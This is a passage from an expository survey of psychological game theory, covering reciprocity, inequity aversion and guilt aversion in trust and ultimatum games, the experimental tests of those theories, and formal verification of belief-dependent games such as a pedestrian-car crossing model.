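With c = 10 and θ = 0.05, she accepts any offer above 2. With θ = 1, the formula guarantees acceptance only above about 8.3, so it does not guarantee that she accepts an even split. A sensitivity of 1 is therefore extreme when payoffs are around ten, and the 14s are not a prediction about typical people.

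### Inequality without beliefs

A responder might also reject a greedy offer because she dislikes getting less than the proposer. Economists call this inequity aversion. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 theory, as Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger describe it, a person with a given payoff is worse off the more the other player's payoff differs from it. Suppose the responder loses α for each unit she is behind. Accepting the greedy offer is worth 1 − 8α to her and rejecting it is worth 0, so she rejects if α is above 1/8. A proposer who knows this makes a fair offer. Nobody's expectations affect the payoffs, so the modeller needs only an ordinary payoff table and backward induction.

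Inequity aversion can also explain conditional cooperation. In Rabin's prisoner's dilemma with X = 1, suppose each player loses β for each unit by which she is ahead. Against a cooperator, she gets 6 − 6β from defecting and 4 from cooperating, so she cooperates if β is above 1/3. Against a defector, she defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, so Rabin's argument against unconditional altruism does not apply to this theory.

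The theories differ when the proposer has no choice. If the rules force him to offer 9 and 1, the offer is neither kind nor unkind, and a purely reciprocal responder accepts it whatever her θ. A responder with α above 1/8 still rejects it, because the amounts are the same. The theories also differ when his only alternative to 9 and 1 is to keep all 10. Offering her 1 is then the kinder option, so reciprocity gives her no reason to reject it.

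The evidence is mixed but mostly suggests that intentions matter. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger cite one experiment in which only the final distribution mattered, and several which suggest that both reciprocity and distribution matter, with reciprocity clearest in responses to unkindness. Battigalli (2020), in *Reciprocity*, concludes that many experiments count against theories based on distribution alone, but that few have directly tested theories in which reciprocity depends on beliefs.

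Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007) ran one of these direct tests in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, using a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game. They recorded what players did, what players expected others to do and what players thought others expected. This let them check each choice against the player's own beliefs, without assuming those beliefs were correct. About 80% of first movers made the choice that was best for their material payoff, best according to sequential reciprocity, or both. Nearly all of the other 20% were kinder than the theory predicts. Second movers behaved as the theory predicts.

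The 80% is weak evidence for reciprocity because it includes people who may have been maximising their money. The second movers' choices are more informative, but inequity aversion also predicts that some people will reject unequal offers and return cooperation. Measured beliefs can help to separate the two theories. If two responders face the same greedy offer and are equally sensitive to reciprocity, reciprocity theory predicts that the one who thinks the proposer expected a rejection has more reason to reject. Under inequity aversion, that belief makes no difference. Dhaene and Bouckaert found that players' beliefs were accurate on average in the prisoner's dilemma. In the ultimatum game, however, proposers overestimated how often responders would reject unequal offers, whereas the equilibrium calculations assume that beliefs are correct.

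## The trust game, guilt and beliefs that change during play

In a trust game, one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who then decides whether to share the proceeds. Suppose Ann can opt out, which leaves her and Bob with 5 each, or trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives each of them 10, or keep everything, which gives him 14 and her nothing. If both cared only about money, Bob would keep everything, so Ann would opt out and both would end up with half of what sharing would have given them.

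The outcome can change if Bob dislikes letting Ann down, a motive that economists call guilt aversion. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, analyse a game with these incentives. Let τ be the probability that Ann gives to Bob's sharing if she trusts him. By trusting him, she expects to get 10τ. If he keeps the money she gets nothing, so his utility is

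14 − 10θτ,

where θ is his sensitivity to guilt. Sharing is worth 10 to him, because Ann then gets at least what she expected. He therefore shares if 10θτ > 4. Bob can't observe τ, so he has to use his own average estimate of it. With θ = 1, his choice looks like this:

| Bob's estimate of τ | Utility of keeping the money | Utility of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
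| 0.5 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 |

If θ is below 0.4, Bob keeps the money even if he thinks Ann was certain he would share. If θ is higher, his choice depends on how strongly he thinks she expected him to share. If Bob shares to avoid guilt, he never feels any, so an observer may see no sign of the emotion that determined his choice.

### What Bob learns from being trusted

Ann can have 5 for certain by opting out, so trusting Bob makes sense for her only if 10τ is at least 5, or τ is at least 1/2. If Bob believes that Ann is rational, he can infer from her decision to trust him that she gave sharing a probability of at least 1/2. His guilt from keeping the money would then be at least 5θ. If θ is above 0.8, this outweighs the 4 he would gain, so he shares. If Ann can follow this reasoning, she is certain that he will share and therefore trusts him. Her certainty makes keeping the money even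 less attractive to him.

This reasoning is called forward induction. A player assumes that an earlier move was deliberate and infers what the other player must have believed to make it. A player using backward induction considers only what can still happen. In an ordinary game with these payoffs, Bob would not need forward induction, because Ann's beliefs would not affect his payoff.

Suppose θ = 1 and, before play, Bob thinks there is a 70% chance that Ann is pessimistic and gives sharing a probability of 0.1, and a 30% chance that she is optimistic and gives it 0.7. His average estimate of the probability she gives sharing is 0.28. If he kept that estimate after Ann trusted him, keeping the money would be worth 11.2 and he would do so. But only an optimistic Ann would trust him. If he takes this into account, his estimate rises to 0.7, keeping the money is worth only 7, and he shares.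 Ann's best choice also depends on whether Bob draws this inference, because she opts out if she knows that he won't.

Bob does not have to be sure that Ann is rational in order to share. Suppose a pessimistic Ann would trust him by mistake with probability ε. By Bayes' rule, his estimate of τ after she trusts him is (0.21 + 0.07ε)/(0.3 + 0.7ε). This is above 0.4 if ε is below 3/7, so he shares even if pessimists make this mistake 40% of the time.

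For θ between 0.4 and 0.8, forward induction does not determine whether Bob shares. At θ = 0.6, he shares only if his estimate of τ is above 2/3, but he can infer from Ann's rationality only that τ is at least 1/2. Ann may also not know θ, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledged in 2009. If she thinks that a fraction q of people have a θ above 0.8 and that the rest feel no guilt, she should trust Bob only if q is at least 1/2.

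An option that Ann never uses can strengthen the inference. In one of their examples, Ann can opt out, which gives each player 1, or invest in one of several projects whose proceeds Bob either splits evenly or takes. Suppose there are two projects, a small one that yields 3 in total and a large one that yields 4. Ann would get 1.5 from the small project if Bob shared, so she would choose it only if she gave sharing a probability of at least 2/3. Inferring this is enough to make Bob share if his θ is above 1.5. Ann can then count on 1.5 from the small project, so she would choose the large one, which gives her 2 if Bob shares, only if she gave sharing a probability of at least 3/4. Bob therefore shares again, and Ann does best to choose the large project. Without the small project, Bob could infer only a probability of at least 1/2 from her choice to invest, and his θ would have to be above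 2 for that to make him share.

### Treating trust as a mistake

Battigalli and Dufwenberg also extend a standard solution for games played in stages, sequential equilibrium, to games with belief-dependent payoffs. Players in a sequential equilibrium have correct beliefs about one another's beliefs from the start. If somebody makes an unexpected move, the others treat it as a slip and do not revise their view of what that player expected. With θ = 1, the trust game has three such equilibria:

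| Ann's choice | Probability that Bob would share if trusted |
|---|---|
| Trust | 1 |
| Opt out | 0 |
| Opt out | 0.4 |

In the second equilibrium, Bob is sure that Ann expects him to keep the money. If she trusts him anyway, he concludes that she did so by mistake, feels no guilt and keeps the money. This equilibrium exists however large θ is, because θ multiplies an expectation of zero. In the third, Bob is indifferent about keeping the money, but a 40% chance of getting 10 isn't enough for Ann to trust him. Only the first equilibrium is consistent with forward induction.

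Sequential equilibrium is hard to defend when players care about intentions. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that in a sequential equilibrium, Bob might respond unkindly to Ann's unexpectedly generous act because he still believes she meant to be unkind. They also construct a game in which forward induction leads to an outcome that no sequential equilibrium produces.

### Restrictions of the 1989 theory

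In the theory that Geanakoplos and colleagues published in 1989, a player's payoff depends on what happens and on that player's beliefs before play. In a dynamic psychological game, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg define it, player i's payoff is

uᵢ(z, μ, s₋ᵢ),

where z is the whole course of play, μ contains every player's beliefs at every point, and s₋ᵢ is the other players' plans.

Including beliefs at every point allows for updating. Bob's guilt depends on what he thinks Ann expected after he has seen her trust him, so a model that records only his initial belief cannot express the forward-induction argument. Each player in the new theory has a separate belief for every point the game could reach. If an event E is part of an event F′, which is itself part of F, these beliefs must satisfy

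μ(E | F) = μ(E | F′) · μ(F′ | F).

This is a form of Bayes' rule. As in perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the rule doesn't determine what Bob should believe if Ann trusts him after he had thought she never would. The modeller then has to add an assumption, such as forward induction or the slip of the hand.

Payoffs can now depend on other people's beliefs as well as the player's own. For example, an unemployed woman may care whether her neighbour thinks she is trying to find work, and a doctor may care how anxious a diagnosis makes a patient. Bob's guilt can depend directly on Ann's τ, which is simpler than making it depend on his estimate of τ. He makes the same choices in both versions, because he has to average over the possible values of τ in each.

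A player's expected payoff depends partly on her own plans. Suppose that after Bob shares, Ann can throw her 10 away. If she planned to do so from the start, she expected to end up with nothing, so Bob does not let her down by keeping the money, even if she was certain he would share. His guilt disappears, although the moves and Ann's belief about him are the same as before.

A player's own plan can also affect her utility, although the basic 2009 model excludes this. Suppose Ann can take 0.6 for certain or bet on a coin toss that pays 2 or nothing, and disappointment lowers her utility by 2 for each unit by which she falls short of her expectation. If she plans to take the 0.6, she gets 0.6 by taking it and 0.4 on average by switching to the bet. If she plans to bet, she expects 1, so she gets 0 on average by betting and −0.2 by switching to the certain payment. She has reason to stick to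 either plan once she has made it, even though planning to bet leaves her worse off than planning to take the 0.6.

The 1989 theory also considered only equilibria. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's general version of forward induction instead eliminates combinations of strategies and beliefs in rounds. The first round removes those in which a player is irrational. The next removes those in which a player fails to believe the others are rational at some point where rationality could still explain their moves, and so on. They prove that at least one combination always survives if payoffs are continuous. In the trust game with a high enough θ, only one combination is left, in which Ann trusts, Bob shares and both expected this.

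Even in this broader theory, emotions affect only what players want. Bocconi University's *Psychological game theory* notes that the theory cannot yet model anxiety or anger that impairs a player's thinking.

### Do people keep promises out of guilt?

Guilt aversion can lead a player to honour a promise that nobody can enforce. Suppose θ = 1 and Bob thinks Ann puts the probability that he will share at 0.3, so he would keep the money. If he promises to share and believes that this has raised her estimate to 0.8, his utility from keeping the money falls from 11 to 6, and he does better by sharing. The promise would have no effect if both players were selfish.

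Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested this in a game with the same average payoffs. If the second player shared, a die roll gave the first player 12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. A first player who got nothing therefore could not tell whether the second player had kept the money or the die had come up 1.

They ran 15 sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with 24 to 36 participants in each, and used three sessions for each of five versions of the game. In one version, nobody could send a message. In another, the second player could write a free-form message to the first before play. Two more versions repeated these but raised the payoff for opting out from 5 to 7, which makes trusting less attractive. In the last version, the first player wrote the message. The second player always chose without knowing whether the first had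 trusted them, and the choice counted only if the first had.

After the players had chosen, the researchers asked the first players to guess what proportion of second players had chosen to share, and asked the second players to guess the average answer of the first players who had trusted. A guess within five percentage points earned $5. Charness and Dufwenberg found that second players who thought others expected more of them were more likely to share, both with and without messages, which is support for guilt aversion. Reciprocity would predict the opposite, because trusting is less kind when the first player expects to profit from it. Promises to share also greatly increased cooperation.

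A possible objection is that the participants wanted to look good to the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, designed to remove the influence of an outside observer. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

It is harder to show that promises work through expectations, because a promise raises what the other person expects, but the speaker may also simply want to keep his word. In *Why do people keep their promises*, Vanberg (2008) points out that the 2006 experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the promise and the higher expectations always came together. In his own experiment, he gave some players a new partner after the messages. The new partners did not know about the switch, so those who had been promised something still expected the promise to be kept. Players honoured their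 own promises more often than promises that others had made to their new partners. Guilt about disappointing someone cannot explain this difference, because players believed that their partners' expectations were equally high in both cases.

### The false-consensus objection

The link between guesses and choices in the 2006 experiment may also arise because players' own choices shape their guesses. People tend to assume that others think as they do (the false-consensus effect). Suppose that half of second players always share, the other half never do, and none of them cares what the first player expects. If the sharers guess that first players put the chance of sharing at 70%, and the others guess 30%, then everyone with a high guess shares even though nobody feels guilt. Charness and Dufwenberg also collected the guesses after the choices, so participants could have adjusted their guesses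 to justify what they had done, although the $5 gave them a reason to be accurate.

In 2010, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues published a test that avoids this problem. They asked first movers what they expected, then told each second mover the partner's answer before the second mover chose. The first movers did not know that the researchers would pass their answers on, so they had no reason to exaggerate. If the false-consensus explanation is right, hearing the answer should not affect the second mover's choice. But a guilt-averse Bob with θ = 1 would share if Ann's answer was 70% and keep the money if it was 30%. Ellingsen and colleagues found almost no relation between the disclosed expectations and the second movers' choices.

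However, an average can hide opposite reactions. In 2015, Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner reported that expectations strongly affected individuals in dictator games, in which one player alone decides how much to give another. Some people gave more when the recipient expected more, while others gave less, which the researchers explained by a wish to surprise the recipient pleasantly. The two reactions partly cancelled out in the average.

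People may also ignore expectations they consider unreasonable, which the simple formula for guilt does not allow for. In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg suggest that the taxi passenger from their earlier example might find a driver obnoxious for expecting all her money and enjoy giving him nothing.

The formula also implies that disclosure affects only some people. If Bob learns that τ is 0.7 instead of 0.3, his choice changes only if his θ is between about 0.57 and 1.33. If few people are in that range, an experiment will find little effect even if guilt is common. The theory would then be consistent with the small effect but less useful, because guilt would predict little about how people respond to different expectations. A modeller who estimates θ from the correlation in the 2006 experiment will probably overstate it. A model that gives everybody a positive θ also ignores people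 who react in the opposite way.

### What a verification tool would have to represent

Kwiatkowska and colleagues knew of no tool that computed psychological equilibria before their 2024 prototype, and they leave dynamic psychological games to future work. The prototype cannot handle the trust game or the ultimatum game if the players move in turn. In the trust game, this is because Bob's guilt depends on what Ann expected before she moved.

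The prototype solves games by backward induction, so it would have to solve Bob's decision first, which requires a number for the utility of keeping the money. But this number depends on τ, and Bob's estimate of τ depends on when Ann would choose to trust him, which the program has not yet computed.

Some model checkers handle beliefs about hidden states, such as the position of an obstacle that a robot cannot see. A modeller could treat Ann's expectation as a hidden state with a prior, as in the example with an optimistic and a pessimistic Ann. The program could then update Bob's estimate of it by Bayes' rule. But the modeller would have fixed Ann's expectation in advance, so nothing in the model would make it agree with what Bob does.

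A tool for dynamic psychological games would need a belief for each player at every point of play, including points the players do not expect to reach. *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games* (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019) describes the general theory as involving infinite hierarchies of beliefs, which no program can store in full. But the later survey covers nearly all the models that economists have applied while letting payoffs depend only on first-order beliefs, the players' own and other people's. In the trust game, the program would need only τ and Bob's probability distribution over it, although τ can take any value between 0 and 1.

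The user would also have to choose how players interpret surprises. Suppose θ = 1 and the property to verify is "if Ann trusts Bob, he shares". This property holds under forward induction but fails in two of the three sequential equilibria.

The model would have to include the players' plans and what each player learns after the last move. Ordinary game models leave out what players learn at the end because it cannot affect anyone's choices, but in a psychological game it can. For example, if Bob minds being blamed, he may behave differently when a die roll keeps Ann from knowing what he chose.

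A solver for arithmetic constraints can easily check a single step of the reasoning, for example that τ ≥ 1/2 and θ > 0.8 together imply 10θτ > 4. Generating such constraints automatically is harder, because each round of elimination applies to strategies and beliefs together and starts from what the previous round left.

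## A pedestrian and a car over several rounds

The 2024 prototype can solve games with several rounds if the payoffs in each round depend only on what the players expect in that round. Kwiatkowska and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which a pedestrian wants to cross a road as a car approaches. The car has the right of way and can slow down or keep its speed. The pedestrian can wait or cross illegally.

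### One encounter

Let p be the probability that the pedestrian crosses and q the probability that the car slows. The car's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slows** | p, 1 − q | 1 + p, 1 + q − μp |
| **Car keeps its speed** | 2 − p, 2 − q | 1 − p, q − μp |

In the payoffs, p and q are expectations, which match the real probabilities in equilibrium. The term μp is the pedestrian's fear of a penalty for jaywalking. It grows with the expected probability that he crosses, which makes sense if, for example, the police watch a crossing more closely where people often jaywalk.

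The car's expected payoff is 2p for slowing and 2(1 − p) for keeping its speed, so it should slow if p > 1/2. The pedestrian's expected payoff is 2(1 − q) for waiting and 2q − μp for crossing, so the pedestrian should cross if 4q − 2 > μp.

If the pedestrian never crosses, the car keeps its speed. Waiting is then worth 2 to him and crossing 0, so this is an equilibrium for every μ. If both players mix, the car must be indifferent, which requires p = 1/2. The pedestrian must be indifferent too, so 4q − 2 = μ/2 and

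q = 1/2 + μ/8.

At μ = 2 the car slows with probability 3/4, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues report. Since q cannot exceed 1, this equilibrium requires μ to be at most 4.

There are also equilibria in which the car always slows. Crossing is then worth 2 − μp and waiting is worth 0. The pedestrian crosses for certain if μ is at most 2, and with probability 2/μ if μ is between 2 and 4. If μ exceeds 4, 2/μ is below 1/2 and the car would no longer slow, so no equilibrium with crossing remains.

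| Range of μ | Pedestrian crosses | Car slows | Chance that he crosses and the car keeps its speed | Payoffs (car, pedestrian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 |
| Up to 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 + μ/8 | 1/4 − μ/16 | 1, 1 − μ/4 |
| Up to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 2 − μ |
| 2 to 4 | 2/μ | 1 | 0 | 4/μ, 0 |

Kwiatkowska and colleagues plot equilibria for several values of μ and report that only waiting remains at μ = 5. Their paper does not give the general formulas or the cut-off at 4, but both follow from its payoffs.

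In the mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian crosses half the time however strong his fear, but the car slows more often as his fear grows, so the chance of a dangerous crossing falls from 1/4 without fear to 1/8 at μ = 2. Fear has no effect in the equilibrium where he always waits. Nobody expects him to cross, so μp is zero, and he waits only because the car isn't slowing.

The other expectations in the table cancel when the payoffs are averaged. Without the fear term, the players face the same choices as in an ordinary game where each gets 2 if exactly one gives way and 0 otherwise. If a fixed fine F replaced the fear, the crossing equilibria would disappear once F exceeded 2. The limit for μ is twice as high because a pedestrian who crosses half the time feels only half of μ.

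For any positive μ, the equilibrium in which the pedestrian waits has the highest total payoff. At μ = 1, a tool that reports only the highest-payoff equilibrium would therefore find no crossing, even though another equilibrium has a 19% chance of a dangerous crossing.

### States and transitions

Kwiatkowska and colleagues model repeated encounters as a concurrent stochastic game, which goes back to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley. The game has a set of players, a set of states with one initial state, and a list of the actions open to each player in each state. All players choose at the same time. A transition function δ(s, a) gives the probability of each next state, where s is the current state and a is the combination of chosen actions. Each player collects a reward in every round, and here the game ends after k rounds.

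In the psychological version, each player has a separate belief for every state, and the reward in a state can depend on that belief. The beliefs must be local, meaning that they concern only the actions players will take in the current state. Player i's total payoff along a path is

Σ [rᵢ(sⱼ, bᵢ(sⱼ), aⱼ) + rᵢ(sⱼ)], summed over j = 0, …, k − 1,

where sⱼ and aⱼ are the state and the actions in round j, bᵢ(sⱼ) is the player's belief in that state, and the second term is a reward for passing through the state.

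In the repeated crossing game, the state contains the round number and two counters that run from 0 to 10. One counter goes up by 1 when the car slows and down by 1 when it keeps its speed. The other goes up by 1 when the pedestrian waits and down by 1 when the pedestrian crosses. Since people do not notice everything, the counters change only with probability γ, the attention parameter.

The counters affect payoffs through expectations. Where the one-shot payoffs use the probability that the pedestrian waits, the new ones use the average of that probability and one-tenth of his counter. The car's counter enters in the same way, but the fear term still depends only on p. Both counters start at 0 and cannot go lower, so the model treats a pedestrian with no history like one who has always crossed, which is questionable.

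### Solving the last round first

Kwiatkowska and colleagues look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form an equilibrium from every state onwards, including states that the players would reach only by mistake. Their algorithm works by backward induction:

1. Give every state a value of 0 for each player when no rounds are left.
2. For each state with one more round to play, build a one-shot psychological game. A player's payoff for a combination of actions is the reward in that state plus the average value of the next states, weighted by their probabilities.
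3. Solve this game by support enumeration, as in the confidence game, and choose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.
4. Record the strategies, take the players' expected payoffs as the values of the state, and go back one round.

With two rounds, μ = 1 and full attention (γ = 1), the best equilibrium in every state of the last round is for the pedestrian to wait and the car to keep its speed. This gives the car 1.5 plus a twentieth of the pedestrian's counter, and the pedestrian 2 minus a twentieth of the car's counter. If the players do the same in the first round, the pedestrian's counter rises to 1 and the car's stays at 0. The last round is then worth 1.55 to the car and 2 to the pedestrian, which brings their totals to 3.05 and 4.

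The car's later payoff depends only on the pedestrian's record, so slowing in the first round would not change what the car gets in the last. The pedestrian's actions likewise don't affect its own later payoff, so looking ahead gives neither player a reason to act differently. At μ = 1, the algorithm's usual rule therefore selects "wait, keep speed" in every state the players can reach, for any γ and for up to ten rounds.

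Choosing the best equilibrium in each state does not always give the best result for the whole game. The threat of a bad equilibrium later can sometimes sustain cooperation in earlier rounds, but the algorithm discards bad equilibria before it reaches those rounds.

### Why beliefs have to be local

When the algorithm solves a state, the only unknowns are the probabilities of the actions in that state. If a payoff depends on an earlier expectation, as Bob's guilt does in the trust game, that expectation is another unknown.

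Suppose a pedestrian gets angry if he expected a car to slow and it didn't. In the first round, the car either slows or keeps its speed. If it slows, it gets a payoff of 1 and the game ends. If it keeps its speed, the pedestrian can wait, which is worth 0 to him, or step out and block the road, which is worth 2e − 1, where e is the probability he assigned to the car slowing before it chose. The car gets 2 if he waits and 0 if he blocks it.

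If the pedestrian plans to block the road, the car does better by slowing. He will have expected this with certainty, so e = 1 and blocking would be worth 1 to him. If he plans to wait, the car keeps its speed, so e = 0 and blocking would be worth −1. Both plans are equilibria. The second round is worth 0 to the car in one equilibrium and 2 in the other, and backward induction has to assign it a value before solving the first round.

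In an example this small, a program could solve the second round for every possible value of e and then look for one that is consistent with the first round. In a game with hundreds of states, the payoffs in a late state could depend on many earlier probabilities that are still unknown.

Payoffs may depend on earlier actions if the state records them. In the crossing game, the two counters record these actions, but they cannot record what anyone had expected.

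### Ten rounds and 506 states

After j rounds, each counter can have any value from 0 to j, so there are (j + 1)² possible states. Over ten rounds this adds up to 506, counting the final states in which nobody moves. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report the following sizes and average computation times:

| Rounds | States, if γ is above 0 | Time with γ = 0 | Time with γ between 0 and 1 | Time with γ = 1 |
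|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 | 0.76 s | 5.97 s | 4.82 s |
| 8 | 285 | 1.33 s | 25.7 s | 23.1 s |
| 10 | 506 | 2.09 s | 58.7 s | 51.9 s |

With γ = 0 the counters never change, and ten rounds need only 11 states. Partial attention more than triples the number of transitions at ten rounds, from 1,661 to 5,446, but adds only 13% to the time, which suggests that most of the time is spent solving a game at each state. The players move in 385 of the 506 states, and each of those has nine combinations of supports, so trying them all requires solving 3,465 nonlinear programs. With three actions per player, the number would be 18,865.

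Each state can have several equilibria. To look beyond the best one, Kwiatkowska and colleagues had the program pick an equilibrium uniformly at random in each state, and they ran this ten times for each number of rounds and each γ. Computing every combination of equilibria was impractical because, at μ = 1, each of the 100 possible states in the tenth round has three equilibria, which allows 3¹⁰⁰ selections (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) for that round alone.

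On average, the pedestrian crossed less often when γ was higher, and his payoff rose, particularly in longer games. The car slowed less often, and its payoff stayed fairly stable. Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider this desirable because the car has the right of way.

The decrease probably comes from how the equilibria sampled in different rounds affect each other, though with only ten runs, chance may also contribute. The payoffs of a single round do not explain it. In the last round's mixed equilibrium at μ = 1, a pedestrian with a better record of waiting crosses more often, with probability 19/30 if his counter is at 9 and 1/3 if it is at 0.

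### Why an average does not prove safety

The one-shot game at μ = 2 has three equilibria. The chance of a dangerous crossing is 12.5% in the mixed equilibrium and 0 in the other two. A program that samples the three evenly would report an average of about 4%, although nothing in the model makes the players switch between equilibria at random. That average would meet a safety requirement of at most 5% risk, but two players in the mixed equilibrium would still face a risk of 12.5%.

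Combining the averages for each player's behaviour can also give a misleading estimate of risk. Across the same three equilibria, the pedestrian crosses with an average probability of 1/2 and the car keeps its speed with an average probability of 5/12. Multiplying these gives a risk of 21%, five times the real average, because the pedestrian crosses most often in the equilibria where the car slows most often.

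More samples would make the averages more precise but would not rule out a dangerous equilibrium. If one selection in ten were dangerous, there would be a 35% chance that ten independent runs included no dangerous selection. The sampled results illustrate how the players might behave and can reveal a danger, but a safety proof has to cover every equilibrium.

For a single encounter, the solver could search each support for the equilibrium with the highest chance of a dangerous crossing, instead of the highest total payoff. It would find a chance of 1/4 − μ/16. Over several rounds the search is harder, because the choice of equilibrium in a later state can change which equilibria exist in earlier ones. The most dangerous equilibrium overall may not be the most dangerous one in every state.

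A designer who already has a plan can ask the easier question of whether that plan is an equilibrium. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) defines this problem for plans in which each player's strategy is a finite-state machine that may randomise. A stricter version requires the plan to be an equilibrium after every possible history, so it would cover a pedestrian who steps out by mistake. A positive answer shows that nobody gains by deviating from the plan, but not that people will follow it rather than another equilibrium. The payoffs in this work also do not depend on beliefs.

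### Beliefs in the property instead of the payoffs

A designer may also want to verify a claim about beliefs, for example that a pedestrian never trusts a car more than its driving justifies. Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) propose a logic for such claims in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*. It extends a standard language for probabilities over time with operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and trust. A formula can state that Alice trusts Bob to share with a probability of at least 0.7, or that she will almost surely trust him to that degree eventually.

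The logic has separate operators for trust in someone's competence and trust in their disposition. Suppose a pedestrian thinks a driver is patient with probability 0.8 and hurried with probability 0.2. A patient driver always intends to brake, but a hurried one may or may not. Any driver who intends to brake has a 0.95 probability of stopping in time.

Competence trust is calculated from the best intention open to each kind of driver, and is 0.95 because either kind could brake. Disposition trust is calculated from the worst intention each might adopt, which gives 0.95 for the patient driver and 0 for the hurried one, or 0.76 on average. If the pedestrian thinks that hurried drivers brake half the time and then sees this driver stop, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the driver is patient to 0.89 and disposition trust to 0.84. The property "disposition trust is at least 0.8" therefore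 changes from false to true.

These beliefs are about the current state of the system, including other agents' goals and intentions, so they resemble beliefs about types in a Bayesian game. The user specifies how goals and intentions change, and the checker computes what follows. The framework does not compute an equilibrium.

Huang and Kwiatkowska illustrate the difference with a trust game in which Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If she invests with him, they have $40, which he can split evenly or keep. Bob would keep it, so a selfish Alice does not invest. The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers had changed this result by adding 5 to Bob's payoff for sharing and subtracting 20 from his payoff for keeping the money, so that sharing is worth 25 to him and keeping is worth 20. Huang and Kwiatkowska keep the original payoffs and have Alice invest only if her trust in Bob's willingness to share is at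 least 0.7. Her trust rises when he shares and falls when he doesn't.

Beliefs in this framework can depend on everything an agent has observed, unlike the local beliefs of the 2024 prototype. As a result, no algorithm can check every formula, even when only one agent's beliefs matter. Each observation can produce a new probability distribution, so an agent may go through infinitely many beliefs. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in an extended paper with the same title, prove the result using probabilistic automata, machines that read a string of letters and change state at random. If an observer sees only the letters, her belief that the machine is in an accepting state equals the probability that it has accepted the string. An algorithm that could decide whether her belief ever reaches a given level could also decide whether the machine accepts some string with at least that probability,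 and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

Three restricted versions of the problem are decidable:

| What the formula describes | Main restrictions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Events within a bounded number of steps | Limited nesting of beliefs about beliefs | Exponential time at most, and PSPACE-hard |
| Long-run behaviour | One agent's beliefs, no nesting, no probabilities of having a belief | PSPACE-complete |
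| Whether an agent becomes certain of a fact that stays true | Certainty only, not degrees of belief | Polynomial time |

The time needed for the first version grows exponentially as the formula grows, but for a fixed formula it is polynomial in the size of the model. In the 2019 paper, the second version also requires formulas about beliefs to keep the same truth values whenever the same states remain possible, even if the probabilities have changed. This excludes many systems in which trust builds up gradually. Huang and colleagues had not yet built a model checker and planned to start with the bounded version, because the restrictions on the other two make them less practical.

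### Unknown transition probabilities

The results for the crossing game also assume that the modeller knows γ exactly, but an estimate from traffic data would have a margin of error. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) lets the user give an interval for each transition probability. An imaginary extra player, nature, then picks the worst values within those intervals.

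If two players have directly opposed interests, nature sides with one of them, and the resulting guarantee holds for every probability in the intervals. For example, the guarantee could be that a drone reaches its target with a probability of at least 95% whatever other aircraft do. If the players' interests are not directly opposed, nature tries to minimise their total payoff. The solution is a robust Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile that remains an equilibrium for every possible choice by nature.

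The crossing game with an ordinary fine shows how demanding robustness is. Suppose the fine is 10 and the police catch a jaywalker with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, so the expected fine is between 1 and 3. "Slow, cross" is an equilibrium if the expected fine is 1 but not if it is 3. The mixed equilibrium is not robust either, because the car's probability of slowing has to change with the expected fine. Only "wait, keep speed" is an equilibrium across the whole range. He and Parker point out that some games have no robust equilibrium, even if every exact version of the game has an equilibrium.

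He and Parker have implemented the method in PRISM-games. For games with opposed interests, they report that it performs about as well as verification with exact probabilities. For repeated crossings, it could give one result for a whole interval of γ instead of requiring a separate run for each value. But its rewards depend only on states and actions, so it does not yet cover the pedestrian's fear. The intervals also apply only to transitions, so a modeller who knows only that μ is between 3 and 5 would still have to check separately whether the pedestrian might cross.

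## A cyclist and a self-driving car modelled both ways

Someone about to cross a road may not know whether a person or a computer is driving the approaching car. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models this situation as a Bayesian game between a cyclist and a vehicle at a zebra crossing. Kwiatkowska and colleagues later turned the same example into a psychological game, so the two kinds of model can be compared on the same numbers.

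The cyclist can yield, get off and walk across, or cycle across. The vehicle can go or stop. Drivers in the example must stop for a cyclist who walks, but not for one who rides. The vehicle is self-driving with probability p, which is also the share of self-driving cars in traffic. The cyclist's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Self-driving car goes | Self-driving car stops | Human driver goes | Human driver stops |
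|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyclist yields** | 5, 7 | 3, 10 | 8, 15 | 6, 1 |
| **Cyclist walks** | −400, −500 | 15, 15 | −400, −400 | 15, 7 |
| **Cyclist cycles** | −500, −300 | 20, 15 | −500, −200 | 20, 7 |

Michieli and Badia chose these numbers rather than estimating them from data. They made a collision far worse than a delay, and worse for a self-driving car than for a human driver because people are less willing to accept a machine's mistakes.

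When a self-driving car stops for a walking cyclist, its payoff is 15 in the slides of Michieli and Badia's talk and −15 in the payoff table of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, though the latter's combined formula implies 21. The difference does not affect the equilibria below, because the cyclist never walks. Whatever the vehicle does, she gets more on average by cycling with probability 3/4 and yielding with probability 1/4 than by walking.

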